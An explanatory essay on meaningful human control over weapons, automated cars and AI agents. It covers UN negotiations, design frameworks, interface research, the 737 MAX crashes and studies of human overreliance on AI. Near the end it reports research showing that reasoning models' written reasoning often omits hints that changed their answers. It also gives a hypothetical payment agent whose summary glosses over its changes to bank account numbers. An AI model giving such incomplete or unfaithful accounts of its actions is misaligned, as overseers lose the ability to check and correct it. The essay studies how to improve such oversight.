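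The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that suggests targets. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people may have worked on the attacks at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each, but that pace makes it more plausible that a reviewer would approve everything. A bill in the Senate would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI unless they incorporate "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill extends the phrase to planning but does not define it.

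### The United Nations talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants a treaty that preserves "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it also proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene in time.

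Britain has used several of the competing terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, reports that a 2024 British defence publication requires "appropriate human oversight", while the wider policy refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

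Diplomats in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons tried a similar compromise. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, includes a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer, and "context-appropriate" lets states argue about how much of each they need.

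The dispute continued after the compromise. Reaching Critical Will reported that, at a meeting before the group's March 2026 session, some participants complained that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for meaningful human control or the newer formula. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, reported that other delegations still opposed the concept of human control itself. The ICRC told the meeting that the text should go beyond repeating existing law by clarifying how that law applies to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures.

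The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A United Nations transcript describes the result as a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", wording that left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed, and that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of delaying.

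Eleven weeks later, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide what to do with this work. Their Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist, a legal news site, reported that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to prevent one because the convention works by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the effort for a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

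The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Russia's argument is somewhat persuasive in the case of the reviewer. The laws of war already require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it has not done that, and no new treaty is needed to establish fault. Existing law is much less clear about a machine that selects a target hours after launch, because the officer had no particular target to verify. The ICRC's request for specific measures addresses this gap.

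A requirement of "meaningful human control" should also rule out blind approval, since Article 36 introduced the phrase to exclude people who merely press a button when prompted. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" rules it out less clearly. Approving everything without thought is not judgement, but a state could argue that in some contexts, such as defence against incoming missiles, it is appropriate for people to judge only when to switch the system on. Neither phrase yet appears in a treaty on autonomous weapons, so ignoring them does not in itself break a treaty rule.

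### The case for and against vague wording

The United States told the UN in 2016 that "appropriate" is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates, according to Just Security. A ship's crew under missile attack and a pilot looking for a vehicle in a town should not have to follow the same procedure. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control and later worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, said the directive's drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies.

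Vague wording also makes agreement easier, and the September consensus would have been unlikely without it. But at the November conference, states that had accepted the same text still disagreed about whether it should bind them, and each could interpret "context-appropriate" in its own way.

Unclear terms can also mislead the public. Just Security argues that they prevent companies and citizens from understanding the consequences of their positions. The official's claim that a human is always in the loop was more reassuring than the directive justifies, and readers who knew only the phrase "human judgment" would have had no reason to doubt the official.

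The strength of a vague rule depends largely on who interprets it. "Solely automated" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", but regulators and judges independent of the lender can decide what it means, and in the credit-scoring case they gave it a demanding interpretation. The Defense Department, by contrast, writes Directive 3000.09, applies it and decides whether its own weapons comply. The Senate bill would partly change this by requiring the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing, which would let outsiders assess whether the human judgment had been appropriate.

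Britain now wants an agreement that is not limited to weapons. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and Russia both belong to the G20, so British negotiators may face the same choice between a precise text and one that everybody will sign.

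## Turning the definitions into design requirements

The laws and treaties give engineers few instructions specific enough to build from. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand and stop a high-risk system, but a team designing a car has to decide which streets the car may use, how early it should alert the driver and what it should record. To help with such decisions, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2022) proposes four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. The 13 researchers, who include van den Hoven and Abbink, brainstormed what would satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions in practice.

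One of their two examples is an automated car that can complete a whole journey without help. Its driver may let go of the wheel but must stay alert and take over when the car shows a message and sounds an alarm. The car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention, and the manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do by itself. Suppose this car is travelling at 30 miles per hour towards a primary school just as the pupils come out.

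### Where the car may drive itself

Car makers already specify an "operational design domain" for automated driving, which lists the conditions the system can handle, such as types of road, weather and other road users. The human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to a moral operational design domain, which also covers where the machine ought to operate and which moral reasons it must respect there. They illustrate the difference between "can" and "ought" with a hammer, which can injure people but ought to be used only on nails.

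On a dry afternoon, the street outside the school may be well within the ordinary domain, with clear lane markings, an accurate map and a legal speed. A moral domain would also have to account for children who run into the road without looking. It might allow the car to use the street only at 10 miles per hour, or not at all when school starts and ends. Whoever writes it must consider other people's reasons too, because an older driver who relies on the car to collect a grandchild would lose some independence if the car could not use that street.

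A manufacturer that specified only road types and weather would violate this property. The machine also has to stay within the domain, so a manufacturer that wrote "not near schools at closing time" in the manual but let the car drive there anyway would violate it too. Some limits are easy to enforce. Geofencing can keep a vehicle out of an area on a map, much as software in some aircraft blocks pilot commands that would exceed safe limits. A rule such as "take special care around children" is much harder to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundary will stay blurred because people disagree about morality, and they want people rather than the machine to decide when to depart from it.

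### What the driver and the car assume about each other

People and machines that share a task need compatible representations of it, including who is doing what, what each can do and what is happening around them. The representations can differ, as long as they don't lead to contradictory expectations. Suppose the driver has seen the advertising and assumes that the car slows down for schools, while the software keeps to the speed limit and depends on the driver noticing the children. The car then doesn't slow down, because the driver and the software are each set to leave that task to the other.

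The designers also have to decide what the software should represent about a pedestrian. It might record only position and path, or also height, age and likely intentions. A child and an adult at the same point on the pavement may do very different things next, so software that treats them alike misses a reason to slow down.

Training, a good display and the car's movements can all correct the driver's assumptions. If the car brakes gently well before the school, the driver can notice its plan in time to object. Software can also try to infer what people want from what they do, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that the technique is enough, because people do not plan as rationally as it assumes. For example, a driver who always passes the school at 35 miles per hour may be inattentive rather than willing to accept the extra risk to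 the children.

### Whether the driver can do what they are responsible for

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take this principle from earlier research on human–machine systems. It amounts to a simple ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Authority is what the design and the organisation permit someone to do. Ability includes skill, attention, tools, information and time. The driver in the example has the authority to brake, steer or take over at any time, but may not have enough time to do so. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers about 13 metres every second, so it would travel between 27 and 350 metres during the takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds that Calvert and colleagues cite. If the alarm sounds 40 metres before the crossing, the driver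 has about three seconds. A manufacturer that still holds the driver responsible for what happens next violates this property.

The system could sound the alarm earlier, monitor the driver's attention, or stop the car safely if nobody responds. Otherwise, responsibility has to move to people who are better able to prevent the harm, such as the engineers who decided when the alarm should sound. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only people can have, so it cannot move to the car.

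People can also lose ability as they use a system, as drivers lose skills they no longer practise. The same ordering applies to the other example, software that scores job applicants' video interviews. A manager who has the final say on hiring but signs whatever list the software produces has authority but does not use the ability to judge the applicants.

### Who made the decision, and whether they knew it

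The last property requires explicit links between what the machine does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences must know at the time that they are responsible for it (the forward link). After something happens, other people must be able to identify the decisions that led to it (the backward link).

If an engineer sets the car's speed near schools at 25 miles per hour and thinks of this as a matter of passenger comfort, the forward link is missing, even if a log records the engineer's name. If the engineer thought carefully about the children but nobody kept a record, the backward link is missing. Both links are missing if the car learned the speed from recordings of human drivers and nobody considered whether it was suitable near a school.

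Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which does not require a record of anyone's decisions. They want the record so that others can inspect the link. One way to create it is to write down how each requirement follows from a value. "Protect children" might lead to "be able to stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked van", and then to a maximum speed for streets with parked cars. An engineer who later wants to raise that maximum can see why it was set.

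According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system must have at least some of each of the four properties to be under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee it. They do not say how much of each is enough. Their claim that all four are necessary is most convincing for complicated machines. A hammer, for example, needs no written moral domain, because everyone knows what hammers are for.

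### Who else can change the system

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe what a well-controlled system should be like. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, is more concerned with who can make it so and keep it that way. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, cars and healthcare, along with related ideas such as designing AI so that people can contest its decisions, and derived nine principles:

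- Distinguish "proximal" control, close to the machine's operation, from "distal" control by designers, regulators and society.
- Satisfy the tracing condition.
- Satisfy the tracking condition.
- Consider the whole system, including how its parts interact.
- Use meaningful human control both to design new systems and to evaluate existing ones.
- Keep improving control through proximal and distal updates.
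- Involve a broad range of affected and knowledgeable people.
- Make clear how the person and the machine share control or hand it over.
- Build in redundancy, so that a single failure does not cause a catastrophe.

Calvert's framework arranges the people and organisations involved by their distance from the machine. The machine and its user are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. The next level contains designers, manufacturers, user training and the machine's immediate surroundings. Government, regulators and wider society are furthest away. To apply the framework, a project first identifies the parts of its own system. It then works out who can control the machine directly, who can influence it from a distance, whether those people have the necessary knowledge and ability, and how the machine will respond to human reasons.

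This adds an account of how control can improve after a product is on the road. Suppose a child runs out near the school and the driver brakes just in time. The driver will probably be more careful there in future. This is a proximal update, and it does not help anyone else. The manufacturer could make a distal update by lowering the speed in every car's software, and the town could close the street when school ends.

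Calvert also adds redundancy, which the theory of meaningful human control had not included. The Tempe crash shows why redundancy is important, because Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking beforehand.

Proximal updating is less convincing. Calvert expects users to gain control as they gain experience, but experience can also lead to automation complacency. A driver who has passed the school 200 times without trouble may be less prepared than a new one. Calvert also counts a machine's own learning as a proximal update, but a car that changes its behaviour may no longer do what its driver expects.

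The framework helps less with tracking than with tracing. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture and leaves the machine's technical design out of the paper's scope. A company could therefore complete the diagram of who influences whom without finding out whether its car slows down for children.

### Different ways to divide the decisions

Another approach starts from what people can realistically keep in mind. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes reusable ways of organising people and machines. The patterns differ in who exercises control, when, and whether over single actions, goals or a joint activity. Each of these choices has three options, which makes 27 combinations, and the paper discusses the five that matter most in the military debate.

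| Pattern | How people exercise control | What people need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs or supervises the machine while it acts. | Situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next | A soldier flying a small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | Several people share this work. | Situation awareness across the team, and good communication | A Reaper drone's pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and intelligence analyst |
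| Prior | A person gives precise instructions, and the machine later acts alone. | The ability to anticipate every morally important situation | The Harpy, which searches for a specified type of radar for up to two hours and attacks it |
| Goal-based | A person sets a goal, and the machine chooses the actions. | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | A fictional "slaughterbot", which hunts a person from a picture of their face |
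| Human–machine teaming | People and machines coordinate throughout the task. | Justified trust in the machine as a member of the team | Two soldiers and two robot dogs searching a building |

Under prior control, people make the moral decisions in advance. For example, someone sending a drone to photograph a village chooses a route that avoids sacred buildings, so the drone does not have to judge what is sacred. But if the drone comes across a funeral procession, it has no instructions for how to respond, and van Diggelen and colleagues think the person may have lost meaningful control.

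Their test for prior control is whether the person's expectations matched what the machine met, which makes control partly a matter of luck. Suppose two operators send drones over two villages without asking about funerals, and only one drone meets a procession. The operators were equally careless, but only one fails the test. A better test would be whether an operator's expectations would be accurate across the situations the drone is likely to meet. Someone could also check this before launch.

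Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that an operator can have meaningful control over the Harpy, because the operator needs to predict only two hours ahead and the weapon is not meant for places as unpredictable as cities. But an ambulance could park beside the radar within two hours, so control depends heavily on the choice of area. They reject the slaughterbot because its operator is unlikely to know how it would treat people who look alike, a partly hidden face or a target surrounded by bystanders.

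Real-time control suits unpredictable and risky tasks but may be impossible if the enemy jams communications, the machine must keep radio silence, events move too fast or there are too many machines. The other patterns avoid some of these problems but can make it harder to say who is responsible. Van Diggelen and colleagues thought the AI of the time was not yet good enough at teamwork for human–machine teaming. Better AI could remove that obstacle, but people would still need time and evidence to develop justified trust.

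An organisation can write its choice of pattern into its rules. Calvert describes Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal for "if-then" rules, in which the "if" part specifies a weapon's mission, location and way of working, and the "then" part specifies the human control required.

The car near the school combines two of the patterns. The driver sets a goal by choosing a destination, and also has to supervise the car in real time. If the driver stops watching, only goal-based control remains, and few drivers understand the software well enough to rely on it alone.

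### Control across the whole organisation

Van Diggelen also belonged to HFM-330, a research group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). The group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), identifies 17 possible methods for ensuring control, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The methods range from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. The group found no universal solution.

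The report's main claim is that meaningful human control belongs to a whole sociotechnical system (the people, machines, organisations and rules that work together) and is not a simple attribute that a machine has or lacks. This control needs attention throughout the system's life. The report's "bowtie" model connects individuals and machines with organisations and society to show how the different methods relate to one another.

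Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes the stages the group used. Engineers design the system and others test it, then operators train for a particular mission, carry it out and review what happened. Law, policy and organisational culture influence every stage. If the system moves to a new environment or engineers retrain its model, people may have to repeat earlier stages quickly, even in the field.

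Looking beyond a single machine also matters because people may control each machine separately but lose control of several together. An operator who can easily stop one drone may be unable to cope if ten raise alarms at once. But a broad view of control makes it harder to tell when an organisation has done enough.

### How to tell whether it worked

The NATO group drafted sample requirements that engineers could test. Boardman and McNeish list them under six headings: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. One requires the system to give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace "sufficient" with a measurable criterion, and will probably need to test it with real users.

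A requirement based on average takeover time can hide drivers who need much longer. Suppose ten drivers try the car in a simulator. Nine take over in 5 seconds and one needs 25, so the average is 7 seconds. An alarm that sounds 8 seconds before the school crossing meets the requirement but is far too late for one driver in ten.

Other measures cover different parts of control. Calvert describes an earlier score for tracing in automated driving, which rates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. *Team Metrics* (2024) calls for measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness when several people control several drones. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a mathematical method for estimating how much a person causally contributed to an outcome, but say its simplifying assumptions need work before it fits realistic settings.

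To validate such a measure, researchers would have to show that it predicts something people care about. They could score several cars, introduce faults in a simulator and check whether drivers of the higher-scoring cars catch more of them. Calvert reports no such test of the tracing score, and says that research on measuring meaningful human control is still under way and tends to be specific to one field. The NATO STO summary of a 2024 symposium also concluded that robust measures still needed development. Even a validated measure would cover only part of the concept, because a simulator can't show whether it would be fair to blame drivers who fail to brake in time.

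Another objection is that a company could satisfy a checklist without giving anyone real control. Boardman and McNeish describe a similar worry, raised in the UN talks, about "nominal human control", where an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy but gives them little or no influence. A car maker could have a 40-page moral domain, a training video, an early alarm and a complete log of its engineers' decisions, and the driver could still be asleep outside the school.

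Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could reply that a sleeping driver lacks the ability to control the car, so the design fails one of the four properties. They also say that checking whether a machine stays within its moral domain requires careful study of how it interacts with the people around it, not a simple yes-or-no check. This is a good defence of the properties, but it may not change how companies use them, because inspecting documents is much cheaper than studying drivers.

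A practical test would be harder to pass with paperwork alone. After an hour of uneventful driving on a closed track, testers could make the car fail to react to a dummy child and record how many drivers brake in time. Even then, volunteers who know they are being tested may watch the road more carefully than they would on an ordinary trip to school.

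## What an interface must show

In the closed-track test, a driver can brake in time only if they notice that the car has not reacted to the dummy child. The driver can see the child through the windscreen but can't see what the software has detected, so they have to guess whether the car is about to slow down. People who supervise a distant drone or an AI agent have no direct view, and may depend on a display for everything they know about the situation.

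In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection (anticipating what will happen next). *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on military uses of AI, cites a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

### A display for each level

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them with orders and schedules payments, while one employee supervises.

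| Level | What the employee needs to know | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the agent is doing, and in which mode | Live payments, not drafts; 212 of 340 invoices read, 3 unreadable |
| Comprehension | What this means, how uncertain it is, and whether the agent can handle it | One invoice is four times the supplier's usual amount; 14 are handwritten, and nobody has tested the agent on handwriting |
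| Projection | What the agent will do next, and how long remains to act | Payments of £84,000 leave at 17:00, in 11 minutes |

A user who mistakes the agent's mode will misread the rest of the screen. An employee who wrongly thinks the agent is only drafting payments will assume an alarming total can be corrected tomorrow.

The display should also show what has happened, not just what the system has commanded. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. An agent's display has the same fault if it shows "paid" when the agent sends the instruction rather than when the bank confirms the payment.

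To understand a system's output, an operator needs some measure of its uncertainty, and designers often suggest a percentage. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for UNIDIR, asks what an operator should do with an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. Even if the figure is accurate, about 13 of every 100 targets given that probability will not be legitimate, and the operator still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

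The figure also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. Endsley and Jones distinguish uncertainty about the data, about how the system interprets them, about what will happen next, and about whether an action will work. If the cause is a blurred picture, the operator can wait for a better one, but if this type of vehicle is new to the system, another picture may not help.

The National Academies warn that an AI system may not detect its own limits, so designers can't rely on it to flag the cases it can't handle. The payment agent, for example, might report high confidence even when it has misread a handwritten invoice. If the interface automatically compared each case with a list of the conditions that engineers have tested, it would alert the employee to untested conditions even when the agent was confident.

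Such information helped in a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which participants chose whether to accept a software agent's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. When the display added the agent's reasoning to the basic plan, participants correctly accepted its advice 11 per cent more often and correctly rejected it 12 per cent more often. Adding the agent's uncertainty increased correct acceptance by another 2 per cent and correct rejection by another 14 per cent. The gain in correct rejection matters for oversight because a supervisor who can't spot bad advice adds little protection.

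The National Academies found similar benefits in other studies, but those tested such different information that they do not show which items matter most. Researchers also disagree about when people should receive this information. Endsley and others favour real-time displays because a system that learns can change after its operator's training. Miller argued in 2021 that people in demanding military operations are too busy to evaluate an AI system while it works, and should learn about it in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. The best time probably depends on the item. The employee can learn in advance that the agent may misread handwriting, but only a live display can show that today's batch contains 14 handwritten invoices.

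### Control panels or partners

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants designers to build visible control panels instead of machines that act as partners. In his essay "Human-Centered AI" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls debating this in 1997 with Pattie Maes of MIT, who imagined software agents that would take the initiative because they knew their users' interests.

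In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) begins by putting automation and control on separate axes, so that a design can score highly on both. A phone camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, but photographers see the picture before they take it and can touch the screen to focus on something else. The scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 instead has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, and each step towards automation takes some control away from people.

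Such designs keep the relevant objects and actions in view, respond to everything the user does, and show progress and completion. A lift does this with a lit button, a floor display and a tone on arrival. Passengers know where the lift is and when it will come, although few could explain how the software assigns lifts to floors.

Shneiderman thinks a good control panel can often make an explanation unnecessary. In his lecture slides, he contrasts a report that explains a mortgage decision afterwards with a screen that people can explore beforehand. An applicant might use the screen to lower the loan amount and see whether the decision changes. This would be more useful than learning the reason for a refusal after someone else has bought the house.

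Shneiderman objects to treating AI systems as partners because people are responsible for the results and so must be able to anticipate what the machine will do. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that people should keep the final authority but describes AI systems as both tools and possible collaborators. Puscas reports a proposal for systems that request the operator's input when the system cannot determine what to do. Such a request fits the idea of a partner, but a warning on a control panel could serve the same purpose.

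Control panels work best when designers can list the important objects and actions in advance. They can do this for a camera or a lift, but not for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs. A panel for such an agent could still show which files the agent has changed, how much money it has spent and what it has permission to do. Shneiderman's examples show that high automation and high control can coexist, but the examples are mostly mature products with familiar tasks. The 2020 paper calls for objective measures of control, without which it is hard to tell how widely the approach applies.

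### Displays in weapons

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Puscas, the overly complex display misled the crew into thinking the airliner was descending towards the ship. The crew also trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much to challenge its identification of the airliner as a fighter. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision.

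Governments at the UN talks have responded by asking for interfaces that are "readily understandable". Puscas warns that designers may take this as a request for simplicity. Many of the specialists Puscas draws on think that a simple screen only hides a system's complexity. For instance, if one green light summarises 40 sensors, an operator cannot tell that the only sensor covering a nearby road has failed.

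Designers can organise the display around the operator's task instead of showing all 40 readings, which would not help much. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers let them point it where they needed without separately controlling the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

Puscas also argues that good design cannot replace training. An American army psychologist concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A system that keeps learning makes training harder, so some researchers want interfaces to show how the system has changed.

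A very informative display could even be unfair to operators. Puscas raises the possibility that the person using a fully transparent AI system would bear all the blame for an error. Yet that person might have had only a few seconds to find the relevant fact among hundreds of others.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows that people can lack awareness at all three levels even when a system uses no machine learning. The aircraft's new engines affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When an angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again.

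On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensors disagreed by 21 degrees, according to a presentation published by SINTEF (2020). The NTSB reported that on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, the captain's sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the other. In both cockpits, a control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew told air traffic control that they had a flight control problem, but nothing on their displays identified MCAS.

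In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS. The pilots' manual did not describe the software either. The Lion Air pilots could feel the nose dropping, but they did not know which system was responsible, that it was acting on a false reading, or that it would act again.

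Boeing's tests suggested that pilots might need more time than federal guidelines assumed. According to Business Jet Traveler's account of the committee's findings, the guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator.

The aircraft was also supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’* (2019) reported that the alert worked only on aircraft with a separate indicator, which Boeing sold as an extra. It did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing's engineers found the fault in 2017, but the company told the regulator only after the Lion Air crash, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019).

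Boeing argued in *737 MAX Updates* (2019) that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe, because pilots' procedures and training depended on other instruments. This is partly right, since the alert alone would not have revealed MCAS to pilots who had never heard of it. But it might have helped before the fatal flight. Mechanics fitted the faulty sensor on the evening of 28 October, and the crew of the next flight had similar problems but landed safely. A working alert would have given that crew a specific fault to report and the mechanics a reason to check the new sensor before the fatal flight the next morning. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the crash, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*.

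Designers of aircraft interfaces have to consider people outside the cockpit. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) points out that people control an aircraft over different timescales. Pilots make decisions from minute to minute, while airline managers use recorded data to plan maintenance from week to week. A warning that comes too late for the pilots may still help the mechanics.

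### Whether explanations help

The 737 MAX pilots needed to know why the nose kept dropping. People may naturally want similar explanations from AI systems, and in the husky-and-wolf experiment, explanations helped students recognise a bad classifier. But someone who supervises a system at work has to decide whether to accept a particular answer, which is a different task.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, and in some conditions it also gave explanations. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve the results further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

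In an invented example, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a person accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the final score is 80. With explanations, the person accepts 76 right answers and 15 wrong ones, for a score of 81. Overall accuracy has hardly changed, but the person now misses 15 of the system's 20 errors instead of 10, which is a worse result if the person's job is to catch errors.

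The problem remains with newer language models, which can write fluent explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

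Explanations can have this effect because people treat them as a sign of competence. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations increased trust or reliance even though they added no meaningful information. Most explanations also give reasons only for the answer the system has chosen, so a reader doesn't see the case against it.

Checking also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with 731 people who solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve. This may be why sources helped in the 2025 experiment, since a reader can open a source and look for the claim. When software highlights the word "wonderful" in a sarcastic review, the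 reader still has to work out what the reviewer meant.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

An interface can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with advice from a simulated AI system. Some had to give their own answer first, others had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

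People who commit to an answer may also become too reluctant to change it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, so the procedure did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

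If each independent judgement takes two minutes, a reviewer with 200 job applications needs almost seven hours for that step alone. An organisation could require independent judgements for borderline cases and a random sample of the rest, so that reviewers stay in practice and the organisation learns how often they disagree with the software. This step would not help a pilot who has only a few seconds to act.

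Designers might also aim explanations at the mistake a person is likely to make. In an experiment with 628 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary explanations with ones that explained how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make. The contrasting explanations improved people's decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. This suggests that people can learn from explanations, even if explanations are a poor safeguard against a particular wrong answer.

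### Agents' plans, logs and summaries

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, so its supervisor has much more to check than a single answer. One option is to review the plan before the agent starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out when necessary. But people easily trusted an agent too much when its plan merely seemed plausible.

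A full log records what the agent actually did, so it avoids the problem of a misleading plan, but few people can read all of it. Developers of agents told Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) that they had difficulty finding errors in long agent conversations. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes the researchers' response, a tool that includes a visual overview of the history. If even developers need such a tool, ordinary users are unlikely to manage with the raw log.

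A summary is shorter, but if the agent writes it, the supervisor depends on the system they are supposed to check. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both and may have different rates, but the experiment shows that a detailed account of a model's reasoning can omit something that affected its answer.

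The summary is safer if its most important part comes from records the agent cannot edit. The payment agent might report that it "updated supplier details where needed", while the database shows that it changed three bank account numbers. The employee should see those three changes first, each with a link to the invoice or message behind it. The agent can still explain why it made the changes, and the employee can check the explanation against the documents.

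### Too many alerts

The Lion Air pilots lacked one important piece of information but had plenty of warnings. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that Indonesian investigators found the crew could not effectively manage the combination of multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls. Several of the warnings came from the same faulty sensor, and grouping them under that cause could have given the pilots one problem to consider instead of several. Engineers can group warnings this way only if they understand in advance how a fault spreads, which is harder to predict for an AI agent working on unfamiliar tasks.

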